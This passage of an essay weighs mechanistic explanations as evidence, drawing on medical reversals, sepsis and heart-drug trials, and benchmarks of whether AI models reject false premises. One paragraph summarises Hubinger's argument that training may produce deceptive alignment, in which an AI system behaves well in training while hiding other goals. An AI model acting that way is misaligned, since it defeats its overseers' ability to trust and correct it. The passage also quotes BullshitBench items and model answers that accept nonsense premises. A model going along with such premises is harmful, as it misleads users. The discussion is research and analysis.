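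Howick also lists putting babies to sleep on their stomachs among the practices that rested on a wrongly identified mechanism. The usual argument was that a baby lying on its back might vomit and choke. Parents could easily imagine this, and the advice seemed harmless. Researchers later compared babies who had died suddenly in their sleep with babies who had not, and found that sleeping on the stomach was more common among those who died. Health authorities then told parents to put babies to sleep on their backs. Choking was a reasonable concern, but the argument didn't consider whether sleeping on the stomach might increase the risk of death in some other way.

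### A hundred trials of one idea

In each of these cases a mechanism failed once or a few times, but sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, gives a longer run of results. For decades most researchers have believed that sepsis kills largely because the patient's immune response gets out of control and damages the organs. If that is right, a drug that calms the response should save lives. In 1985 a research team protected mice from death by blocking their response to a molecule found in the outer wall of some bacteria, and many companies and laboratories set out to do the same for people.

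*The Emperor Has No Clothes?* (Alcock, 2018) reviews the trials that followed. Antibodies against the bacterial molecule failed in several human trials. Researchers then tested eritoran, which stops the molecule from activating its receptor, in 1,961 patients. It did not reduce deaths at one month or one year. By 2014 another reviewer had counted more than 100 randomised trials of drugs that alter the immune response in sepsis, and none had led to a lasting treatment.

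Activated protein C, a natural substance that limits both clotting and inflammation, seemed for a time to be an exception. Patients with sepsis who have low levels of it are more likely to die, so giving them more made sense. In 2001 investigators reported that it improved survival, and the FDA approved it. Later trials found no benefit, and a combined analysis found more bleeding. The drug went off the market in 2011. The plausible mechanism had helped to make a single favourable trial seem more reliable than it was.

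Doctors were similarly disappointed when they tried to control other measurements. Severely ill patients often have high blood sugar, and an early trial suggested that strict control with insulin saved lives. In a later trial of about 6,000 patients, 27.5% of those under strict control died, compared with 24.9% of the others. Investigators also tried lowering the body temperature of patients with sepsis. They stopped the trial early, when 44.2% of the cooled patients and 35.8% of the others had died within 30 days, although this difference could have been due to chance.

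Alcock concludes that the immune response in sepsis may often be helpful, and that fever and clotting may be ways of fighting the infection. Other researchers blame the failures on the choice of patients, the timing of the drugs, or the exhaustion that can follow an overactive immune response. Each account would explain the failures, so we can't tell from them alone which is right. However, in one of two recent large trials of steroids, patients given a combination of two steroids had slightly better survival. Alcock doubts this result because it depended on when the investigators counted the deaths.

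These trials give an approximate base rate for immune drugs in sepsis. Many tested variants of the same few drugs, so they do not amount to 100 independent ideas. Still, nearly every drug had a proposed mechanism, and many had worked in animals. A doctor in 2014 who heard a clear explanation of how a new immune drug would cure sepsis should have remembered that the earlier drugs had clear explanations too.

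### Counting the reversals

A medical reversal happens when doctors adopt a practice and later learn that it does not work. To estimate how often this happens, Herrera-Perez and colleagues searched three leading medical journals, two of them for 2003 to 2017 and the third for 2011 to 2017. They found 3,017 reports of randomised trials, of which 1,644 tested established practices. In 415 of those, the established practice was no better than an older or simpler one. The team dropped 19 of these cases because a systematic review, which combines the evidence from many trials, contradicted the trial. That left 396 reversals, or 13% of all the trials and about 24% of the trials of established practices.

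Vinay Prasad and colleagues published the best-known count in 2013, listing 146 reversals from the third journal's 2001 to 2010 issues. Niven, Mrklas and colleagues (2015) report in *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* that 27% of the articles in that review re-examined an established practice, and 40% of those found evidence for reversing it. The share is lower in cancer care, where Haslam, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13%. Doctors had been using these practices for a median of at least nine years before the trial that reversed them, and in one case for 50 years.

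Many of the 396 reversals on the longer list concern practices that had a simple, sensible explanation for why they should work. The table gives five of them, with the results Herrera-Perez and colleagues report.

| Practice | Why it seemed likely to work | Result in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy through the liver's artery for bowel cancer that has spread there | More of the drug reaches the tumour | Median survival of 14.7 months, against 14.8 with chemotherapy into a vein |
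| Thigh-length compression stockings after a stroke | Pressure on the legs prevents clots | Clots in 10% of patients, against 10.5% without stockings; more side effects |
| A silicone ring around a short cervix in pregnancy | The ring takes pressure off the cervix | Early birth in 12.0%, against 10.8% without it |
| Machines that compress the chest after cardiac arrest | A machine does not tire as a paramedic does | 5.8% survived to leave hospital, against 9.9% with compressions by hand |
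| Padded hip protectors for older people | The padding absorbs the force of a fall | 18 fractures among 276 people, against 20 among 285 without them |

The first row shows the same pattern as the heart drugs. A later review found that delivering this kind of chemotherapy directly to the liver shrank more tumours, as the explanation predicted, but patients did not live longer.

These percentages do not mean that 24% or 40% of medical practice is useless. Investigators are more likely to test an established practice when they already doubt it, and editors of leading journals may prefer surprising results. Herrera-Perez and colleagues also counted a practice as established if doctors used it even occasionally outside research. Systematic reviews confirmed only 53% of the 396 reversals. Reviews were inconclusive for 28%, and 20% had no review.

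The counts also do not show how many of the reversed practices rested on a mechanism alone, which is a more serious limitation for judging explanations. Niven and colleagues reviewed 109 publications about abandoning low-value practices, and only 16 gave the reason doctors had adopted the practice. Ten of those 16 cited observational research, in which treatments are not assigned at random. Hormone therapy, for example, is on the list of reversals, but it had both a mechanism and a large body of observational research behind it. So it would be wrong to count all 396 reversals as failures of mechanistic reasoning.

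The counts also leave out the successes. Many effective treatments had a good mechanism before anyone tested them, but no one has counted them. Calculating a likelihood ratio requires knowing how often effective treatments came with a convincing mechanism and how often ineffective ones did. A list of reversals contains only ineffective treatments, so it can show that convincing explanations are common for false claims in medicine, but not how much more common they are for true ones.

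### Was the mechanism to blame?

Holman rejects the usual lesson of the heart-drug case. He argues that the drug industry's influence caused the disaster, and that the evidence for the mechanism was good by the standards of the time. Bernard Lown, the cardiologist who set out the theory about extra beats in a 1978 lecture, said that even frequent extra beats usually needed no treatment. Following his advice would have excluded nearly 85% of the patients the manufacturers planned to sell to. 3M, which made flecainide, persuaded the FDA to approve the drug for a wider group.

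Holman describes how the favourable view came to dominate. 3M published the same dosing trial six times, with different lead authors. Twenty-eight trials had failed to show that suppressing extra beats saved lives, but few doctors heard about them. Roger Winkle, a cardiologist at Stanford, reviewed 140 patients he had treated with encainide and found ten serious incidents. Three journals rejected his article before a fourth accepted it. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) summarises Holman's later account of the meeting at which experts endorsed the surrogate outcome. The meeting's leader had support from several drug companies, most of the speakers favoured the industry's position, and the meeting gave a false impression of agreement.

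Holman's best evidence comes from what doctors did after the trial. The investigators had warned them not to move patients from encainide or flecainide to a related drug. If doctors had been relying on the theory about extra beats, they should have prescribed fewer drugs of this whole class. Instead, sales of one related drug, Mexitil, rose by 45% in the following year, after its manufacturer sent thousands of doctors a dosing schedule for switching. The figures that Anderson and colleagues collected also support Holman. Sales of encainide, flecainide and similar drugs fell by 75%, while sales of the wider class fell by 12%. Since the first group had held at most a fifth of the market, sales of the other drugs must have barely changed.

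This is a strong argument that marketing kept the prescriptions going, but a weaker defence of the mechanism. The companies could sell a heart drug to people with no symptoms because doctors found it plausible that extra beats led to sudden death. The companies also chose which results doctors saw, much as a person who asks a model twenty times can show someone else only the best answer. If Holman is right that the evidence for each step was good, the case is more worrying for anyone who relies on explanations, because a careful doctor could have checked every step, found support for all of them, and still prescribed a drug that more than doubled the patient's risk of dying.

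People on every side of the debate have used the case to support what they already believed. In *Against Evidential Pluralism in Pharmaceutical Regulation*, Sung and Holman (2023) point out that Howick uses it to show that mechanisms are unreliable, while defenders of mechanistic evidence say regulators would have rejected the drugs if they had examined the mechanism more carefully. Sung and Holman suggest judging treatments before the outcome is known. Their example is aducanumab, a drug that clears deposits of the protein amyloid from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its manufacturer had stopped two large trials because the drug seemed not to work, and a later analysis found a benefit in one but not the other. Almost all of the FDA's outside advisers voted against approval, but the FDA approved the drug in 2021 because it judged that removing amyloid was reasonably likely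 to help patients. As with the heart drugs, aducanumab clearly changed the surrogate outcome, and the dispute was about whether that change would help patients.

Some cardiologists now think that their profession drew too broad a lesson from CAST. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* (Tsiachris, Kotoulas and colleagues, 2025) argues that guidelines extended the ban on flecainide to nearly every kind of structural heart disease without relevant data. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than three-quarters of the trial's patients had had a heart attack within the previous 30 days, only about a fifth had a normally strong heartbeat, and over a third had received no treatment to restore blood flow. Patients with stable disease and modern treatment may face much less danger from the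 drug.

Both teams rely mostly on observational studies. In one, 9.1% of patients with stable coronary disease died within three years on flecainide, compared with 19.3% on a different type of heart-rhythm drug. But in another, patients with blocked arteries did worse on flecainide and similar drugs than on an alternative. Doctors choose flecainide for patients they consider low-risk, so the first result could have the same flaw as the early hormone studies. Karakasis and colleagues accept this and say the findings should lead to trials before they change practice. Their argument limits how far the trial's result applies but does not challenge the result itself. It also depends on a mechanism, their reasoning that flecainide is dangerous mainly where heart muscle is short of blood. Only a randomised trial could show whether that explanation is better than the last one.

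### Sound findings without a mechanism

Doctors who insist on a good mechanism can also make the opposite mistake and reject something that works. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna, compared groups of women giving birth and found that fewer died of childbed fever when doctors disinfected their hands. Most of his colleagues rejected this finding. Nobody yet knew that germs cause disease, so Semmelweis could not give an explanation they believed. Howick says that this was arguably why they rejected it, and that countless mothers and babies would have lived if doctors had acted on the comparison alone.

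Barry Marshall and Robin Warren met similar disbelief in the 1980s when they proposed that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, causes stomach ulcers. Many doctors thought that no bacterium could live for long in stomach acid, and they already had a satisfying explanation, that stress and excess acid wore away the stomach lining. In this case, a plausible mechanism made doctors slow to accept a good treatment rather than leading them to adopt a bad one. Antibiotics can cure ulcers that doctors had been treating for years with acid-reducing drugs.

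Some philosophers, including Federica Russo and Jon Williamson, take these episodes as evidence that doctors need both a mechanism and a comparison before they accept a cause. Howick draws the opposite conclusion. The mechanism may have finally persuaded the profession, but the comparison was already good evidence, and patients died while doctors waited for an explanation. Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine fared better. Holman notes that it came into use about 60 years before the germ theory of disease, when nobody could have correctly explained how it worked.

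## When is a mechanism good evidence?

Despite this record, Howick thinks some mechanistic reasoning is good enough to support a treatment without a trial. Some supporters of evidence-based medicine, a movement that ranks medical evidence by the kind of study behind it, come close to ignoring mechanisms and trusting only trials, which he thinks goes too far. He notes that one of their most influential rankings leaves mechanisms out entirely. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2010) argue in *Evidence-based mechanistic reasoning* that a badly run trial is poor evidence too, and nobody takes that as a reason to ignore good trials.

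### Why mechanisms mislead

One of the two problems Howick sees with mechanistic reasoning is that people often identify the wrong mechanism or miss relevant ones. Doctors who bled their patients relied on a false theory about the body's fluids, but even modern biochemistry has many gaps. Howick describes a chart of human metabolism with 49 explanatory notes, some of which mark places where nobody knows the order of two reactions or the route a process takes. Every drug a patient swallows passes through this metabolic system, so nobody can be sure what other effects the drug or its breakdown products will have.

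The other problem is that a correctly identified mechanism can respond unexpectedly to an intervention. Howick cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat. In *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013) mention epilepsy drugs that can cause seizures and antidepressants that can deepen depression. They also report that in the laboratory, St John's wort, a herbal remedy, stimulates enzymes that help break down about half of all known drugs, including many steroids. One might therefore expect it to lower levels of certain steroid hormones in people who take it, but a clinical study found no such reduction, presumably because the body compensated.

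A social mechanism can fail in the same way. A programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu gave mothers and young children extra food, health care and nutrition advice, and severe malnutrition among the youngest children fell by at least a third. A similar project in Bangladesh had little or no effect. Food nourishes children equally well in both places, but many Bangladeshi families gave the extra food to other relatives. Men did the shopping, and in many homes a mother-in-law planned the meals, so teaching mothers about nutrition changed little.

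Howick therefore sets two conditions for trusting mechanistic reasoning. The chain from treatment to outcome must have no known gaps, meaning researchers have identified the mechanisms and established how they behave under intervention. The reasoner must also explicitly allow for complexity, including side effects, chance, and mechanisms with opposing effects.

Howick's example of successful mechanistic reasoning is radiotherapy for large goitres, swellings of the thyroid gland that can narrow the windpipe and make breathing difficult. Researchers had strong evidence that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe. By simple mechanics, a patient with a wider airway should breathe more easily. Howick argues that doctors could therefore infer that radiotherapy would improve breathing, at least in the longer term, since it can make the thyroid swell at first. Investigators ran a trial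 anyway and found that breathing improved. Howick questions whether the trial was ethical, given the strength of the reasoning.

In this example, clinical studies had already shown that the treatment shrank goitres and rarely did serious harm, so only the step from a wider airway to easier breathing depended on reasoning. The case for the heart drugs also left only the last step to inference, but that step concerned the electrical behaviour of a damaged heart, which cardiologists understood much less well than engineers understand air flowing through a tube. A reader who knew little about either subject could have found the two arguments equally clear.

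### The arithmetic of a chain

If a mechanism has five independent steps, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.9^5, or 59%. If each step has an 80% chance, the figure falls to 33%. For the whole mechanism to have a 90% chance of being right, each step would need a chance of about 98%.

Checking some of the links helps only up to a point. If five links are each 80% likely to be true and researchers raise four of them to 99%, the chance that the whole chain is true rises from 33% to 77%. More evidence for those four links can't raise it above 80%, the probability of the unchecked link. An explanation with many well-supported steps can therefore still be doubtful because of one weak step, and researchers usually learn most by testing that step.

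The calculation depends on the links being independent, and Howick warns that in biological mechanisms they often are not. If all five links come from studies of mice, for example, the main uncertainty may be whether people resemble mice in this respect. The links would then mostly be right or wrong together, and the chain could be almost as probable as a single link, up to 90%. At the other extreme, if no two links ever failed together, then with each link at 90% all five would hold only half the time, and with each at 80% they might never all hold.

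The calculation also leaves out other routes to the same effect. If a second, independent chain has the same 59% chance, the chance that at least one of them works is 83%. But another chain may lead to the opposite effect, as in the two coffee stories. If a helpful chain and a harmful one each have a 59% chance and are independent, there is a 24% chance that only the helpful one operates and a 35% chance that both do. If both operate, the result depends on which effect is larger, which can't be worked out from the probabilities of the links.

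The same percentages can also describe the share of patients in whom each step works, rather than the probability that the step is real. If each of five steps works in 90% of patients, independently of the others, the treatment works in 59% of them, which would be an excellent result for many drugs. A step that often fails in individuals can still be part of a true explanation of an average effect. Howick points out that researchers understand fairly well how smoking causes lung cancer, even though many smokers never get it.

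### Does a cause need both a mechanism and a correlation?

Russo and Williamson disagree with Howick about the lesson of childbed fever and stomach ulcers. They wrote in 2007 that "scientists need the mutual support of mechanisms and dependencies" to establish a causal claim. By dependencies they mean correlations of the kind trials measure. They reason that a correlation with no plausible mechanism is probably spurious. For example, places with more storks may have more births, but we shouldn't conclude that storks bring babies. Wilde (2023) gives a harder example in *The EBM+ movement*. A combined analysis of randomised trials found that patients did better on homeopathic remedies than on a placebo, but this did not establish that the remedies worked, because something else could have explained the difference.

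Howick replies that doctors often accept a treatment on the basis of comparisons alone. They use general anaesthetics, and electrical brain stimulation for the tremors of Parkinson's disease, without fully understanding how either works. Russo and Williamson observe that many people did not fully accept Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill's studies linking smoking to lung cancer until researchers had found a mechanism. Howick answers that if governments had acted on the studies alone, life expectancy in many countries would have risen decades earlier. Having both kinds of evidence does not help if both are poor. Doctors who practised bloodletting had a mechanism and had seen patients recover after treatment.

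A trial of prayer is a more difficult case for Howick. In 2000 a researcher randomly divided 3,393 patients who had been in hospital with bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996, and arranged for someone to pray for one group. Patients in that group had had shorter fevers and hospital stays. The prayers could have helped only by changing the past, which seems a good reason to reject the result. Howick says the trial's own weaknesses are enough to reject it. The groups had similar death rates, the researcher may not have chosen the other outcomes in advance, and the median hospital stays differed by only one day. These criticisms are fair, but people probably looked for them because the claim was so implausible, and many readers would have been less suspicious if the trial had tested an antibiotic. A claim with no possible mechanism is less likely to be true, even before anyone reads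 the trial.

Williamson told Howick that they were arguing about different things. Williamson's thesis requires evidence that some mechanism exists, and a randomised trial can provide it by making other explanations of a correlation unlikely. Howick objects that this reasoning is circular if the only reason to believe in the mechanism is that the trial found an effect.

In *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?*, Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) defend the current version of the thesis, evidential pluralism. On this view, establishing a cause requires establishing both a correlation and a mechanism that can account for the size of that correlation, and reviewers should examine studies of both. In *An Introduction to Mechanisms*, Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde (2018) accept that trials alone can be enough if several large, well-designed and independent trials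 consistently find a large effect, but they add that this is rare.

Howick and the pluralists would both accept a treatment that had succeeded in many strong trials, even if nobody could explain how it worked. They disagree about how to proceed when trials are small or conflicting. Howick worries that drug companies would use mechanistic evidence to get weak products approved. Jones and colleagues reply that pluralists require reviewers to consider all the relevant studies, which makes it harder to select only the favourable ones, and that studies of mechanisms are often less reliant on industry funding than trials are.

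The pluralists compare combining evidence from trials and mechanisms to reinforcing concrete with steel, where the concrete resists compression and the steel resists tension. A trial measures the net effect of every mechanism involved, including those nobody has discovered. Evidence of a mechanism makes it less likely that a correlation found in the trial came from bias or chance. Auker-Howlett and Wilde (2019), in *Reinforced reasoning in medicine*, illustrate this with hepatitis C, a viral infection of the liver. Doctors used to treat it with an antiviral drug and interferon, a protein that helps cells resist viruses. The body removes interferon so quickly that patients who took three doses a week still went two days a week without a useful amount, while the virus kept multiplying. Attaching a polymer to the interferon makes it last longer. They argue that this knowledge, together with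 comparative trials, helped justify switching to the longer-lasting version.

The philosopher Miriam Solomon thinks that mechanisms are a source of treatments to test, and that only the tests provide evidence that the treatments work. Auker-Howlett and Wilde reply that how researchers arrive at an idea can affect how likely it is to be right, and Solomon accepts that better knowledge of mechanisms leads to more accurate predictions. If so, a mechanism provides some evidence, though often not much.

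### Evidence of a mechanism, or only a description

Pluralists require more than plausibility before they trust an explanation. Parkkinen and colleagues distinguish evidence of a mechanism from a description of one, and call descriptions without good research behind them "just-so stories". Evidence can come from laboratory experiments, scans, autopsies or animal studies, or from a trial that measures one of the mechanism's steps. A language model's paragraph about caffeine and adenosine receptors is a description, and it provides evidence only to the extent that it is based on such research and reports it correctly.

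The distinction explains some of medicine's failures better than others. Parkkinen and colleagues argue that in many harmful cases nobody examined the evidence for the mechanism, and doctors had little more than a psychologically compelling story. That seems right about the advice to put babies to sleep on their stomachs. They say the same of the heart drugs, arguing that there was little reason to expect that suppressing extra beats would prevent deaths. But they are judging with hindsight, and cardiologists at the time had heart recordings in which an extra beat set off a fatal rhythm. This case better fits Solomon's warning that accounts of mechanisms often give "an illusion of a complete, often linear, narrative".

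The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which classifies substances by whether they cause cancer, formally grades mechanistic evidence. Jones and colleagues describe how it divides its experts into groups. One group reviews studies of people, another reviews animal experiments, and a third judges whether the mechanistic evidence is strong, limited or inadequate. The experts meet to combine their judgements only after these separate reviews. Critics have accused the agency of raising too many false alarms, but its defenders point out that it has classified only a minority of the substances it has examined as known or probable causes of cancer.

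Mechanisms are least controversial when doctors use them to decide whether a trial's result applies to a particular patient. *Mechanisms Matter* notes that even the firmest supporters of trial-based medicine accept this use. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson give the example of benoxaprofen, a drug that worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 but killed some elderly patients once doctors prescribed it. The liver breaks down benoxaprofen, and frail elderly people have weaker liver function, so doctors could have foreseen the danger. Aspirin helps patients whose stroke came from a blocked artery but may harm those whose stroke came from a burst one, and doctors can tell the two apart with a brain scan.

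Parkkinen and colleagues describe a case in which a mechanism led researchers to a fact they could check. About 5% of patients who took the HIV drug abacavir had a severe and sometimes life-threatening reaction, and nobody could predict which ones would. Researchers noticed that the reaction resembled others in which a drug binds to certain molecules of the immune system. They looked at the genes for these molecules and found that the reaction occurred only in people with one variant. Doctors now test patients for the variant before prescribing abacavir, and the reaction has become much less common.

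### What human genes add to a drug's chances

Drug trials are a larger test of mechanisms, because companies usually have a biological reason to expect a drug to work before they give it to patients. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, report that only 5% to 10% of new drugs in early clinical trials eventually win approval, despite strong vetting beforehand. This is a useful but imperfect base rate for well-researched mechanistic explanations, because companies may abandon a drug with a correct mechanism if it is unsafe or unlikely to make money.

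Some of these mechanisms have support from human genetics. If people born with an overactive version of a protein tend to develop a disease, a drug that blocks the protein may prevent or treat the disease. For example, people with overactive PCSK9 have high cholesterol, and drugs that block PCSK9 lower it. This evidence comes from people rather than mice or cells and links the protein to the disease itself, so it helps test the last step of the explanation, which is the step that failed with the heart drugs.

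In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) measured how much more often drug programmes succeed when they have genetic support. They compared 29,476 pairings of a drug's target and a disease with 81,939 known links between genes and human traits. A pairing had genetic support if the target's gene was linked to the same disease or a very similar one. Drug programmes with this support were 2.6 times as likely as the others to get from the first human trials to the market. When the support came from genes that cause inherited diseases, they were 3.7 times as likely.

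Minikel and colleagues give an overall approval rate of about 10% but do not give separate rates for pairings with and without genetic support. Of the pairings that had reached human trials, 6.9% had genetic support. These figures imply an approval rate of about 9% without genetic support and 23% with it. The likelihood ratio is about 2.75, slightly higher than the ratio of the two approval rates. So one of the best kinds of evidence about a drug's mechanism raises its chance of approval from one in ten to a little under one in four, and most drugs that have it still fail. An explanation without such evidence should usually change a reader's confidence less.

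Genetic support predicted a drug's success better when researchers were more confident that they had found the right gene, but the size of the gene's effect on the disease made little difference. This fits the idea that a mechanism is a chain of steps, whose reliability depends on how certain each step is rather than how large its effect is. Genetic support also helped most in the later trials, which test whether a drug works, and least in the first trials, which mainly test safety.

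Researchers found most of the genetic support only after companies had started developing the drugs. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* makes a similar point about earlier studies, and cautions that nobody yet knows how much a company would gain by using genetic support to choose its targets from the start. A genetic link to a disease also doesn't mean that a drug will follow. Minikel and colleagues found that large population studies had linked 862 genes to type 2 diabetes, but only three targets of marketed drugs owed their genetic support to those studies alone. Genes that cause inherited forms of diabetes did much better, with 4 of 19 targeted by marketed drugs.

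### Using a model that is probably wrong

An explanation that is probably wrong can still be useful if it makes predictions. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argues this in his 2022 post *In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models*. His example is whether advanced AI systems will choose their actions by explicit search, generating options internally and comparing them, or by something weirder and more complicated. Hubinger thinks "something weirder" is much more likely, but mainly because it covers so many possibilities, which is also why it predicts almost nothing. A specific model is likely to be wrong in its details, but its predictions may still be fairly accurate if it resembles the truth.

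Hubinger also recommends building several independent models to see whether they agree. He worked out two models of how training shapes an AI system, which differ in whether the result depends heavily on the path training takes. Both led him to expect deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training to hide different goals. He thinks both models are probably wrong in detail, but their agreement makes him more confident in the prediction.

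One commenter objected that this works only when the details of the model do not matter much. Training an AI system to perform a task limits how it can behave, so many different models of its inner workings make similar predictions. Plausible stories about the far future, by contrast, lead to completely different worlds. Hubinger agreed. Another commenter, who had worked in biology, said living systems had turned out to be simpler than he expected, but their structure often differed from what researchers had guessed.

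Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when they share assumptions, as several explanations from one person or one language model probably do. Even when independent models agree, someone still has to test their prediction.

We can test the caffeine story this way. If caffeine raises blood pressure over the years, coffee should raise it more in people who break caffeine down slowly. Palatini's results for people with the gene variant that slows this breakdown agree with the prediction. Because the prediction could have failed, the results are some evidence for the story. But heavy drinkers without the variant developed hypertension less often than abstainers, and the story gives no reason to expect that. Coffee may have a protective effect that the story leaves out, or the drinkers and abstainers may have differed in some other way.

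## Do models explain things that are not so?

Researchers test how often a model declines to explain a false claim by asking it questions with false premises. They hope for pushback, meaning the model rejects the premise instead of giving an answer that accepts it.

Researchers published three early collections of questions with false premises in 2023. Hu and colleagues wrote the questions in FalseQA by hand, including one about how many eyes the sun has. Yu and colleagues took the questions in CREPE from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, such as how power plants store current, which they do not do. For (QA)², Kim and colleagues used questions that people had typed into a search engine. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) report in *MultiHoax* that newer models easily handle questions like the one about the sun. They also point out that some premises in (QA)² may become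 true, such as that a streaming service will get a new season of a cartoon.

Shafiei and colleagues made the false premise harder to notice by making it depend on a second fact. One question was which Iranian won the 125 kg freestyle wrestling gold at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. A model has to work out that this means Rio in 2016, and then notice that no Iranian won that event. Each of the 700 questions came with three plausible wrong answers and "I do not know", which was the right choice. In February 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.5 chose it 46% of the time, GPT-4o 23%, and the weakest of the six models 5%.

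The format may have made the models look worse than they were, because it gave them no option to say that the question itself was wrong. But when Shafiei and colleagues let four of the models write a short explanation with each answer, none improved by more than three percentage points, so most of the wrong answers came with an explanation.

### A hundred questions that make no sense

Peter Gostev of Arena, a company that ranks AI models by users' votes, built a test called BullshitBench from nonsensical questions. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Gostev (2026) says he was surprised by how easily models went along with them. The second version has 100 questions, 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. The project's page, *BullshitBench v2*, which he published under the name petergpt, lists some of the 13 techniques behind the questions. One is to refer to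 a plausible framework that does not exist. Another, the misapplied mechanism, puts a real process where it cannot operate, so a model that accepts the question has to describe steps that never happen.

Three AI models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each grade every answer as clear pushback, partial pushback that still engages with the premise, or acceptance. The final score is the average of the three grades.

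In one question, the user assumes that the indentation style of code and the length of its variable names affect how often programmers release new versions, and wants to separate the two effects. Claude Sonnet replied that nobody could meaningfully measure this. Gemini first said that the question did not strictly make sense, but then called both habits "strong proxy variables for engineering culture".

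This question is less absurd than Gostev suggests. A company with records of many projects could compare indentation with release frequency and might find a correlation, because programmers who use different languages have different habits. Gemini was wrong to call the connection strong without any data.

*BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, an independent analysis of 8,000 of the benchmark's answers, reports that Gemini 3 Pro gave two very different answers to the same legal question. Without extended reasoning, it replied, "There is zero attributable elasticity." With reasoning on, it called the question magnificent and offered to build an answer from cognitive fluency theory, signalling theory and the psychology of litigation. These are real fields of study, so looking them up would not show a reader that the model had used them to explain an effect that does not exist.

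Arena's published account covers 88 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Rates of clear pushback ranged from 2% for GPT-4o-mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude models took the top 11 places. The best model from another company, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, reached 78%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 48%, and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 13%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and in several model families it made the results worse.

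The ranking is out of date because newer models have since come out, but newer models do not always push back more. The pushback rate for Claude models rose from 43% with Opus 4.1 to 91% with Sonnet 4.6, while Google's fell from 48% with Gemini 3 Pro to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The chat version of GPT-5.5, which petergpt added in May 2026, gave clear pushback on 34 of the 100 questions.

### What pushback does to the evidence

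These rates give the denominator of the likelihood ratio. A model that clearly rejects 91% of false premises gives some kind of answer to the other 9%. The numerator is the share of true premises that the model explains. BullshitBench cannot measure this because all of its questions are nonsense, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

If every model explains 97% of true premises, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a ratio of 0.97 ÷ 0.09, or about 11. DeepSeek V3.2, which failed to clearly reject 87% of the questions, has a ratio of 0.97 ÷ 0.87, or about 1.1. The table applies the same calculation to other models and shows how an explanation from each would change the probability of a claim that started at 20%, as in the earlier diet example.

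| Model | Clear pushback | Likelihood ratio of an explanation | A 20% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | 10.8 | 73% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% | 4.4 | 52% |
| Grok 4.20 (multi-agent version) | 67% | 2.9 | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 1.9 | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 1.2 | 23% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% | 1.1 | 22% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% | 1.0 | 20% |

Two users could therefore read equally good explanations of the same claim, and one should end up fairly confident while the other should hardly change their mind. The ratio also rises steeply near the top of the scale. Improving from 91% to 95% would raise a model's ratio from 11 to 19, while improving from 13% to 48% would raise it only from 1.1 to 1.9.

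A model's objections are also evidence about whether a premise is true. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 each wrongly reject 3% of true premises, Claude would reject false premises about 30 times as often as true ones, and DeepSeek about four times as often. An objection is therefore worth taking seriously even from a model that seldom objects.

The base rate matters as much as the ratio. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) classified 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found that about 13% had a false premise. If the other 87% of premises were true, an explanation from the model with a ratio of 11 would raise the chance that a premise is true from 87% to about 99%, while one from the model with a ratio of 1.1 would raise it to 88%. The weaker model would still be right about the premise most of the time,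 but only because most people ask about things that are true. Its explanations would be least helpful to someone asking about a new supplement or a rumour, where true premises are less common.

### How to count a half-hearted objection

The table counts partial objections as acceptance, which can change the results a lot. The chat version of GPT-5.5 clearly rejected 34 questions, partially objected to 39 and accepted 27 outright. If readers ignore the partial objections, the ratio for its explanations is 0.97 ÷ 0.66, or about 1.5. If readers treat every partial objection as a warning, and the model never raises one about a true premise, the ratio for an answer without a warning is 0.97 ÷ 0.27, or about 3.6.

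According to the methodology critique, BullshitBench does not distinguish between noticing nonsense and refusing to engage with it. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash said that "fiduciary intensity" is not a standard legal term, then defined it and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave this answer the lowest score. About 6% of the answers with that score contained an explicit sign that the model had recognised the problem.

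The benchmark's strictness seems mostly right for judging explanations, because a user who asked for a scoring system and received one will probably use it, whatever the first sentence said. But a careful reader can learn something from that first sentence, so a test that ignores it makes some models' answers look less useful than they are. The 6% is only approximate because it comes from an automatic search for certain phrases.

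The judges introduce some error. The methodology critique found that they were not unanimous on 30% of the answers, and that the GPT judge was noticeably more generous to OpenAI's models than the other two were. The Claude judge favoured its own family less than the GPT judge did, though the Claude models' first place might suggest otherwise. These disagreements could move a model a few places up or down, but they are too small to account for the difference between 91% and 13%.

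### From nonsense to plausible falsehoods

A model that scores well at rejecting nonsense may not do as well with false premises that people are likely to hold. Nobody needs to look up research to see that indentation style is an odd explanation for release schedules. But to reject the premise that daily coffee raises blood pressure over the years, a model has to know what long-term studies found, and nothing in the wording of the question suggests that the premise is false.

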